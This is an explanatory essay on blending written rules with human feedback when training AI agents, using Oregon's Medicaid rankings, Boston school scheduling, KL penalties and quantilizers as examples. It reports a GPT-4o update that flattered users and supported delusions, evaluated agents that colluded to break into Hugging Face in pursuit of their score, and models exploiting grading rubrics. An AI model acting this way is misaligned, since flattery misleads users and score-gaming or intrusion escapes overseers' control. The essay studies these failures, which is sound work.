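| Treatment | Cost per patient | Health benefit per patient | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $40 | 0.5 units | $80 |
| Life-saving operation | $4,000 | 40 units | $100 |

The $4,000 that pays for one operation would also pay for 100 tooth caps, which together produce 50 units of benefit instead of 40. A reader who finds the ranking absurd is probably comparing one repaired tooth with one life, when the formula compares 100 repaired teeth with one life. That reader has partly misunderstood the list, but explaining it may not remove the objection, because if the money ran out between these two treatments, the state would cap everyone's teeth and let the surgical patients die. The formula implies that some number of repaired teeth could justify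 that, which many people deny.

Oregon's data were also poor. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with cost-effectiveness estimates from published research. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 1990 list was supposed to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, but its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, which means the two were almost unrelated.

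The correlation was +0.39 for a later list, which the commissioners had not ranked by the formula. That is only a moderate match, and the published estimates also had errors. Still, the commissioners' judgement appears to have brought the list closer to what the formula would have produced with better data. People who called the first list absurd were right to be suspicious of it, even if they accepted cost-effectiveness as a principle.

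The 1990 list is therefore weak evidence against the formula itself. To test the formula, Oregon would have had to repeat the calculation with accurate figures and ask people about any rankings that still looked wrong. Some rankings would probably have looked wrong even then, because better data cannot settle whether many small benefits outweigh one large one.

The commissioners instead sorted treatments into broad categories, such as maternity care and comfort care for the dying, and ranked the categories using public consultation and their own judgement. They then ordered the treatments within each category, mainly by how much good each did, and moved some by hand. Cost no longer directly affected the ranking. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries. Treatment for bacterial pneumonia came first and treatment for babies born without brains came last.

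This list looked more sensible, but Oregon needed federal permission to use it, and on 3 August 1992 the federal government refused. According to the papers in *Medicaid* (1992), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the main reason was that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people and so violated the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Public consultation had helped correct the absurd rankings but had not protected a minority's legal rights. Oregon revised the list again, and the federal government approved a new version of the plan in 1993.

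### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Boston's program and Oregon's formula gave no weight to how people would react to the result, whereas OpenAI gave users' reactions too much weight in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and restored an earlier version within days. Its statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable", behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

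OpenAI had meant the update to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective". The company said it starts from written principles, called the Model Spec, and teaches models to apply them partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

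A thumbs-up records what one person thought of one answer, usually before acting on it. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a hopeless business. They may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises the idea and a thumbs-down to one that lists its flaws. If the business fails six months later, the ratings don't change, and a model trained on them will have learned that praise was the better answer.

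VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. Users, AI experts and former technology executives objected. The strategy was intuitive, because anyone can understand a compliment, but many people who had seen what it did still found it unacceptable.

People's quick ratings helped to produce the flattery that their considered complaints later helped to end. The failure is therefore a strong reason to ask when and how designers collect human feedback, but not a general reason to prefer a written rule. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) adds that, after a fuller review, OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality problems as it would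 for any safety risk. Such tests matter because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, which a persuasive model might raise without helping anyone.

### Agents that attacked another company to learn about their score

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the report's conclusion that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on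 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened. The company later published a technical report and asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate.

The score measured success at security challenges and was not a moral specification. The incident is therefore evidence that capable agents may pursue a score by means that no stakeholder accepts, but it is not evidence that they would have done the same under a moral rule. Nobody involved in the evaluation wanted the agents to attack another company, whereas in Boston the program produced the kind of timetable its designers had asked for and people disagreed about whether it was good.

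### Plans that drew little protest

The same MIT team's bus routes caused far less trouble in Boston than its start times. The district adopted the routes, removed about 50 of them as unnecessary and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), the routing program was in its third year of use, and staff adjusted its master schedule by hand during the year. A new route usually changes a family's day less than a new start time does, so many parents may never have formed an opinion about the program, and their silence is weaker evidence of acceptance than a vote would be.

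People who would have gained from the new start times were also quiet. When the district withdrew the plan, the Boston Teachers Union welcomed the decision but called it difficult news for the many families who were happy about later high school starts, and for schools whose day still ended after 4:10. Nobody counted these families, so we cannot tell from the number of petition signatures whether most people in Boston opposed the plan.

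San Francisco did survey its families after a similar change. Delarue and Martin, now working with Zhen Lian, helped the city choose new start times for all 133 public schools in 2021. Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches, that the team aimed for timetables that were "good enough" rather than the single best one. A simpler estimate of bus costs let the program produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so officials could tick their requirements in a spreadsheet and see what was possible. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

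*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI agents for planning problems of this kind, attributes Boston's failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. San Francisco's success fits that explanation, but families there would have had to rearrange their mornings anyway, because a new state law required later starts for older students and schools had been teaching online during the pandemic. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new process from that of these circumstances.

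*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the team's own paper, reports a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. In *Surprise?*, Patel (2023) analysed 5,773 ratings, mostly from parents, which averaged 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly better than neutral. Satisfaction depended heavily on whether parents had got the time they wanted.

| Start time the parent received | Average satisfaction |
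|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Like the votes in the Democratic AI experiments, these ratings probably reflect how the timetable affected each person more than whether they thought it was fair. Ratings also differed by group, averaging 3.41 among Asian respondents and 2.98, just below neutral, among African American respondents. A plan can go ahead without a public revolt and still leave some groups slightly dissatisfied on average.

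## Mixing human feedback into the reward, the constraints or the rule itself

Combining a written rule with human feedback might avoid both the mistake behind Boston's timetable and the one behind the flattering GPT-4o update. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes this for language models that act as agents. It argues that written moral rewards are cheap and transparent but can't adapt to users with different values. Adding a learned reward could let a model respect its users' moral preferences while still relying on stated values that anyone can inspect. As a position paper, it argues for the combination but doesn't provide evidence that it works.

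How designers combine human feedback with the formal rule matters a great deal. They can add the two scores together, use one to rule out actions and the other to score the rest, correct the rule after seeing how the agent behaves under it, or let feedback change the rule or its weights.

### Adding acceptance to the score

For the nurse's rota, a weighted sum of welfare and acceptance would be

R = W + βA

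W is the number of units of health, and A is the share of stakeholders who accept the rota, from 0 to 1. β (beta) is the number of units of health the designer would give up to raise A from 0 to 1.

| β | Near only | Two hours to the distant patient | Equal shares | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 36 | 32.5 | Near only |
| 10 | 38 | 40 | 37 | Two hours |
| 30 | 42 | 56 | 55 | Two hours |
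| 50 | 46 | 72 | 73 | Equal shares |

The two-hour rota beats "near only" if 32 + 0.8β is more than 36 + 0.2β, so β must be above about 6.7. It beats equal shares if 32 + 0.8β is more than 28 + 0.9β, so β must also be below 40. The designer seems to have a wide range to choose from, but that range depends heavily on how many people accept the two-hour rota.

| Stakeholders who accept the two-hour rota | Values of β for which it wins |
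|---|---|
| 85% | 6.2 to 80 |
| 80% | 6.7 to 40 |
| 75% | 7.3 to 26.7 |
| 70% | 8 to 20 |
| 60% | 10 to 13.3 |
| 55% | None |

A fall from 80% to 75% cuts the range by about two-fifths. At 55%, all three rotas tie when β is about 11.4. Below 55%, no weight selects the two-hour rota, because it lies in the kind of dent that weighted sums cannot reach.

An ordinary survey error could therefore change the result. Suppose 80% of all stakeholders accept the two-hour rota, and the designer asks 100 of them. If β is 30 and the other figures are exact, the rota loses whenever fewer than 77 people say yes, which happens about 19% of the time. If β is 10, it wins as long as more than 60 say yes, which is almost certain. A β of about 11.4 leaves room for the largest error, but a designer who chose it for that reason would be setting the weight to suit a rota they already favoured.

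A weighted sum does not give anything absolute protection. With β at 50, a gain of ten percentage points in acceptance can offset a loss of up to 5 units of health, no matter who loses them.

The weight is even harder to choose when the feedback comes from a reward model. A share of stakeholders has a clear meaning, but the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores can change each time engineers refit the model, and doubling every gap has the same effect as doubling β. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a weighted human reward to the task reward in this way. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from preference data. Its reward is an answer's learned score plus the fraction of rules the answer satisfies, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. Since the fraction can't exceed 1, an answer that breaks every rule loses at most one point,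 and a high learned score can easily make up for that.

### An experiment with simulated car crashes

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a weighted sum that included real people's judgements. The agent takes control of a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and must choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 such scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Under their utilitarian rule, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians.

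Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. The researchers fitted a reward model to their choices and combined it with a coded reward:

R = 0.3 × coded reward + 0.7 × learned reward

The coded part covered basic safety, with an optional extra penalty for each casualty that was off by default. The researchers limited the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so it could favour one action over another by up to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points. The coded reward would have had to differ by more than 14 points between the two actions to be certain to outweigh the learned reward.

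After two million training steps, the agent trained with human feedback followed the utilitarian rule in 42.5% of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without the feedback. In about half the scenarios, the agent trained with feedback broke the rule by sacrificing the car's occupants. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering the car at someone, even when steering would have saved more people, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference.

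The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers acknowledge that with only two raters, they cannot separate a common moral intuition from one person's habits. The two percentages are not directly comparable either. The 42.5% is a test result (17 of 40 scenarios), while the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. The 90.3% can't be a single score on the test set, because 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%. On the matching curve, the agent trained with feedback levelled off near 50%, so the gap is still large.

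A more serious problem is that this agent never swerved left. The scenarios were unbalanced, with swerving left correct in 100 of the 200, so the agent could not have scored above 50% overall. An agent that always swerved left would have scored 50%. Moral intuition doesn't easily explain the pattern, because the agent did swerve right, and a reluctance to steer into people should apply to both directions. So should a preference for sacrificing the occupants, unless that always meant going right.

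A failed reward model would be a simpler explanation of the behaviour. Mbrice and colleagues write that the behaviour is not an artefact of model failure, but in a chart caption they attribute the falling performance to the reward model overfitting to noise in the preferences. They could test the two explanations by checking the raters' original choices. If the raters regularly rejected left turns that would have saved lives, the agent learned what they taught it. If they often approved such turns, the reward model failed to capture those approvals.

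Even a sound version of this experiment would not settle whether the utilitarian rule is morally better than the raters' judgement. Agreement with the rule measures how well the agent learned it, so a low score is a failure only if the rule is better.

### Adding rules to a learned reward

OpenAI had already tried a weighted sum on chatbots. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model that reflected how helpful people found each answer, then added a score for following the company's rules on unsafe requests:

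R = learned reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ (phi) terms are probabilities, estimated by a language model, that a simple statement about the answer is true. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user's morals". The weights w come from pairs of answers that the written policy ranks. For each pair, the fitting procedure applies a penalty of

max( 0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer) )

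The penalty disappears once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the learned reward gives 2 points to a rude refusal and 1 to a polite one, the rules have to favour the polite refusal by at least 2 points. This method deals with the problem of scale because it fits the weights to the learned reward in use.

The researchers compared three versions of a large model. The last column gives the F1 score, an average that is low if either of the other two figures is low.

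| Training signal | Answers free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human safety ratings made the model too cautious. An earlier version refused every harmless request in the evaluation set because the raters had seen too few unnecessary refusals that they could rank low. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand. In another experiment, some raters preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

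The experiment compared two ways of teaching a model the same rules, and teaching them directly worked better than teaching them through human raters. The raters had detailed instructions based on the same policy, so the experiment did not test a rule against people's moral intuitions. Members of the research team who knew the policy well judged the final answers. Their verdicts therefore show how closely the model followed the policy, but not whether users would accept it. Mu and colleagues caution that rules are harder to write for subjective qualities, such as what makes a good essay, and suggest leaving those to human preferences.

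### Limits that the other score cannot buy its way past

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on acceptance can make it a condition:

choose the rota with the greatest W, using only rotas with A ≥ 0.75

This rules out "near only" and selects the two-hour rota, which produces 4 more units of health than equal shares. Any threshold above 20% and up to 80% gives the same answer. At 81%, the choice changes to equal shares and those 4 units are lost, and above 90% no rota qualifies. Survey error can also wrongly exclude the two-hour rota. If true acceptance is 80% and the designer asks 100 people, there is about a 9% chance that fewer than 75 say yes.

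A limit also offers some protection against persuasion. In the earlier example where the agent could talk with stakeholders, acceptance of "near only" rose from 20% to 70%, enough for it to win under a weighted sum with β at 10. A threshold of 75% would still have excluded it. But an agent that could persuade another 5% of stakeholders would meet the threshold, and it would have a strong incentive to do so.

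The designer could instead make the written rule the condition and let people choose among the rotas that satisfy it. The result depends on the rule:

- **At least 30 units of health:** "near only" and the two-hour rota qualify, and more people accept the two-hour rota.
- **At least two hours for every patient:** the two-hour rota and equal shares qualify, and more people accept equal shares.

A condition protects only what the designer writes into it. A guaranteed number of hours protects the distant patient, but a requirement that 75% of all stakeholders accept the rota doesn't, because that patient could be among the other 25%.

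Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, used a rule in a similar way to train language models in mathematics. A program checks whether an answer is correct, and a learned reward ranks the answers within each group:

reward = −a + 2a × s if the answer fails the check

reward = 1 − b + 2b × s if the answer passes

Here s is the learned score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest answer in the group to 1 for the highest. If a and b are both 0.1, failing answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing answers get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. If a + b is less than 1, every passing answer gets a higher reward than every failing one, whatever their learned scores.

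On test problems that are hard to check, one model scored 66.3 after training with the combined reward, compared with 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the learned reward alone. Simply blending the two signals tended to make training unstable. The experiment supports the design for mathematics, where a correct answer exists, but two of its features would cause problems with moral rules.

One problem with the combined reward is that the checker can be wrong. On a set of difficult problems, a standard checker recognised only 38.6% of correct answers. A reward model with a lenient threshold recognised 91.7%, but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. Under the combined reward, a correct answer that the checker rejects scores below every answer that it passes. If a moral rule took the checker's place and mistakenly forbade a good action, human feedback could not raise that action's score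 above that of any permitted action.

The other difficulty arises when every answer in a group fails. Training compares the answers with one another, so it reinforces the failing answer with the highest learned score. This is useful in mathematics, where a near miss may contain sound reasoning, but with a moral rule the agent would learn the most appealing way to break it. A designer could avoid this by giving all rule-breaking answers the same low score.

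### Repairing the rule after training

Both designs so far require the designer to decide in advance how the rule and the feedback fit together. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that starts with the written rule alone and corrects it when the agent behaves badly:

R = written reward + g

The correction g starts at zero. The designer trains an agent on the written reward, then asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as a simple existing procedure. A neural network learns g from these comparisons, and the designer retrains the agent on the corrected reward and repeats the cycle.

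Two additional terms limit the changes. One keeps g close to zero when people's preference agrees with the written reward. When the two disagree, the other term favours lowering the score of the behaviour people rejected over raising the score of the behaviour they preferred, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a formula that scores something too highly. For instance, an agent rewarded for average traffic speed might block the motorway's on-ramps to keep slow cars out. Both terms weaken over successive rounds, in case the formula's errors are of a different kind.

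Suppose the clinic already uses the two-hour rota, and an agent trained on total health proposes "near only". The formula gives the rota 32 points and "near only" 36. If 80% of comparisons favour the rota, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that it should score about 1.4 points more than "near only". Leaving aside the two additional terms, the method would therefore lower "near only" by 5.4 points, to 30.6. The rota would then have the highest score, since equal shares would remain at 28.

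However, the repair may cover only the rotas people have compared. A rota that gives the distant patient ten minutes produces about 35.7 units of health. If the network learns to penalise only rotas that give this patient no time, the agent will choose the ten-minute visit next, and people will have to reject that as well. The method allows for this by repeating the comparisons after each correction, but people have to keep checking what the agent chooses.

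In tests on environments known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The researchers generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so the tests show that the method can recover a known goal, but not how well it works when people disagree or make mistakes. When the formula and the raters conflict, the method normally treats the raters as right. If residents wanted the nurse to visit their street before a poorer one, it would count their preference as a repair.

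### Questions that set the weights

Feedback can also adjust the weights on values that the designer has already chosen. In 2022, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, developed a way to do this with a small number of questions. Their agent first learns a separate reward from each set of expert demonstrations, and designers can add a written reward for the main task. The agent then asks an expert which of two examples of its behaviour is better, and updates its estimate of the weights:

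P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Weights that make the expert's answers likely become more probable. For the rota, suppose the designer thinks β is equally likely to be 5 or 20, and asks the clinic's manager to choose between "near only" and the two-hour rota. If β is 5, "near only" scores one point higher and the manager has about a 27% chance of choosing the two-hour rota. If β is 20, the two-hour rota scores 8 points higher and the manager is almost certain to choose it. Choosing the two-hour rota therefore raises the probability that β is 20 from 50% to about 79%. The method selects questions like this one, where either answer will rule out many possible weights.

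In one test, six people were lost in a small simulated world that also contained a fire. The written reward covered only fighting the fire, and the agent used demonstrations to learn the value of rescuing people. After 25 questions, it saved an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 time steps on the fire. Another agent, whose single reward was learned from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. The new method had an advantage in this test because it also had the demonstrations and the written reward.

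A program answered all the questions, so the experiment involved no human moral judgement. When the researchers made 10% of the answers random, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely. Real people's answers might well be even less consistent.

The researchers also tested malicious feedback. They learned one reward from each of two sets of demonstrations, both of which avoided breaking vases, and then had a simulated expert always prefer the behaviour that broke more of them. The agent still broke fewer vases as training continued, because no weighting of the two learned rewards favoured breaking them. This design protects any value that all the component rewards share, but even good feedback cannot add a value that none of them contains, because feedback only changes the weights. The method also produces a weighted sum, so it cannot reach compromises in non-convex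 parts of the Pareto front.

### Turning a constitution into adjustable weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied adjustable weights to a much longer list of values. They started with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document in ordinary language about how the models should behave. With the help of one of those models, they turned it into a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader can score separately. It has 329 items, of which they used 89:

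R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each s is a language model's score for one type of behaviour, such as overstating certainty. Some types are impossible to judge from a single answer. To detect sycophancy, for example, the grader compares the answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed.

The researchers asked three smaller models to rank answers using the constitution, and fitted the weights to each model's rankings. With Google's Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged flattery even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this weight and replaced it with a penalty, whereas the same fault could have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model. The trained model's rating of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

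They also tried a general safeguard that requires the weight on every desirable behaviour to be zero or higher, and the weight on every undesirable one to be zero or lower. Feedback can then determine how much each value matters but can't make an undesirable behaviour count as desirable. Overall results were similar to those without the safeguard.

A rubric can also keep out a prejudice if none of its items expresses it. The researchers altered a growing share of preference labels to favour stereotyped job recommendations, such as mostly female occupations for women. Models trained with ordinary learned rewards picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric could penalise treating men and women differently, but no item recorded which of them benefited. A rota formula with no term for a patient's street would make it hard for residents to teach the agent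 to favour their own street, although they might do so indirectly through a term for travel time.

Visible weights don't determine which values should take priority. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, answers to risky requests became both more helpful and more harmful. Their feedback came from AI models, though the same procedure could use human rankings. They trained each model on the highest-scoring answers from a fixed collection, which gave it little opportunity to find new ways to exploit the rubric.

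### How models exploit a rubric

Reinforcement learning gives a model that opportunity. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weight of the criteria a grader marked as satisfied, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Three stronger models then checked the grader's decisions.

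With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose steadily, but the improvement was much smaller as measured by three stronger models. Of the criteria the trained model had newly gained credit for, all three rejected 39% early in training on medical questions and 65% by the end. Across all the training runs, about a third of the grading mistakes were credit given for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements. A better grader reduced the share of false credits on medical questions to 15–21%, with no upward trend.

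Better grading solved only part of the problem. The researchers had the three strong models compare medical answers from before and after training with the better grader. The models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% without it. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed, on a seven-point scale.

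| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per condition, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

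Other researchers are working on remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases so they can see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list but cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts.

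Human feedback could help identify criteria missing from the rubric, provided that people judge whole answers without seeing it. A rater who scores answers against the rubric will probably miss the faults it doesn't cover, while one who reads two answers and compares them may notice that the longer one is padded or wrong. Designers could then add a criterion for that fault. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, only AI models made these overall judgements, so patients and doctors might have found different faults.

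## Keeping the agent close to what people do or can approve

Designers can add a missing criterion to a rubric only after someone notices it is missing. They can also leave the written rule unchanged and limit how far the agent may go to get a high score. Some methods keep the agent near a reference policy, which usually imitates what people already do. Another method trains the agent to take steps whose purpose an overseer can understand.

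### A charge for departing from past practice

Suppose the clinic's human schedulers have so far chosen "near only" on 5% of days, the two-hour rota on 35% and equal shares on 60%. These percentages are the reference policy, π₀. A designer can reward the agent for health but charge it for departing from past practice:

average W − λ × KL(π, π₀)

W is health, as before, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the charge. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's policy π differs from π₀:

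KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

For each rota a, the formula divides how often the agent chooses it by how often the schedulers did, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the agent's choices. The divergence is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the schedulers, and it grows as the agent favours rotas they seldom chose. An agent that always chose "near only" would do so 20 times as often as the schedulers did, which gives a divergence of ln 20, or about 3. With λ at 4, the penalty would be about 12 units, leaving 24 of the 36.

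A mixture of rotas scores higher. The best mixture is the one where moving a little probability from one rota to another no longer raises the total. At that point, the quantity

W(a) − λ × ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

is the same for every rota. Solving for π(a) gives the rule

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp( W(a) / λ )

The agent starts from how often people choose each rota and multiplies that by a factor that grows exponentially with the rota's score. "Near only" produces 8 more units than equal shares, which, with λ at 4, multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. The two-hour rota produces 4 more, which multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.7. The weights are then 0.37 for "near only", 0.95 for the two-hour rota and 0.60 for equal shares. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 19%, 50% and 31%.

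| | Near only | Two hours | Equal shares | Average health | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 5% | 35% | 60% | 29.8 | 83% |
| λ = 4 | 19% | 50% | 31% | 31.5 | 72% |
| λ = 2 | 46% | 44% | 10% | 33.4 | 53% |
| λ = 1 | 88% | 11% | 0.4% | 35.5 | 27% |

The agent chooses the two-hour rota most often when λ is about 3.2, and even then only just over 50% of the time, because a lower λ favours "near only" and a higher one favours equal shares. Its choice of rota therefore varies at random from day to day. With λ at 4, the distant patient gets no care on about one day in five, compared with one in twenty under the human schedulers. Residents who said they would accept the two-hour rota have not agreed to a random choice that sometimes leaves the distant patient without care.

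The penalty discourages unfamiliar strategies without forbidding them. If people choose an option only once in 10,000 times, it has to score about 9.2λ more than their usual choice before the agent picks the two equally often. With λ at 4, that is 37 units, more than the nurse can produce in a day. An option that people never choose keeps a probability of zero, however high it scores.

### Human partners in Diplomacy

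Staying close to human behaviour does not always make an agent do worse under the written goal, although the table suggests that it always does. Experiments with Diplomacy, the board game in which Diplodocus surprised its opponents with a German navy, provide counterexamples.

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Diplomacy has seven players, who need one another's help to advance. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that such a game can have a vast number of conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few. If agents trained by self-play could exchange messages,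 for example, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English. An earlier program, DORA, which learned without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game it did well with copies of itself but poorly with agents that played like people.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, 2021) used the KL penalty to combine strength with human conventions. They trained a neural network to imitate human players and used it as the reference policy. On each turn, their agent looked for moves that would score well after subtracting the penalty. They measured its strength by playing it against six copies of the imitation network, and its human-likeness by how often it predicted the orders that people gave in 226 real games.

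With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With milder anchoring to this reference policy (λ at 0.001), it scored about 5% more than agents that searched with no penalty, and predicted human orders about 6% better.

In chess and Go, anchored search also predicted human moves slightly better than pure imitation. For professional Go players, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The anchored programs won more than 85% of their games against the pure imitation programs. But the researchers did not compare them with the strongest unanchored programs, so anchoring may still weaken play in games without partners.

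Bakhtin and colleagues then tested four agents against people. In each of 200 games, one agent played six humans, and nobody knew which player was the agent. An equal share of the points would be about 14%.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with stronger anchoring | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with weaker anchoring | 26% | 3 |
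| BRBot | Finding the best reply to imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the lead over BRBot could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Diplodocus and DORA. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. One said that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

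The tournament is stronger evidence for predicting people accurately than for copying them. Diplodocus assumed values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 when predicting other players, but used 0.0001 for its own moves after the first turn, which hardly anchored them to human play. BRBot had no anchor on its own play and still did far better than DORA, because it had trained against imitations of people. The comparison between imitated and "rational" players in the Democratic AI experiments supports a similar conclusion.

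In Diplomacy, an agent that alienates the other players loses points, so maximising the score already requires some attention to what people will tolerate. Success in Hanabi also depends on human partners. In the nurse's rota example as it stands, "near only" produces 36 units of health whether or not anyone approves. But if that rota caused so much anger that nurses resigned, and this reduced the clinic's health output by more than 4 units, the two-hour rota would be better for health as well as acceptance.

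### Picking at random from the better options

A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy on average but does not limit how much more often the agent may choose a particular option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with such a limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the options in the reference policy by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to how often the reference policy chooses each.

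With q at 0.4, the top 40% of the schedulers' choices is the 5% of days with "near only" and the 35% with the two-hour rota. The quantilizer therefore chooses "near only" 12.5% of the time and the two-hour rota 87.5% of the time. This averages 32.5 units of health and 72.5% acceptance, both slightly better than under the KL charge with λ at 4. That result depends on the example's figures, but *When to use quantilization*, an online explanation of Taylor's proofs, notes that quantilizing achieves the highest score under the written goal for any given limit on how much more likely an option may become.

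No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If harm is never negative, so that one option's benefits can't cancel another's damage, it follows that

average harm ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the reference policy

If the schedulers' choices led to a fatal mistake once in a million days, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 days on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy reference policy would come from.

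The guarantee weakens when an agent makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q at 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as before. Each step may look ordinary even if people would almost never take all ten in a row.

### When the formula is a fair guide to ordinary behaviour

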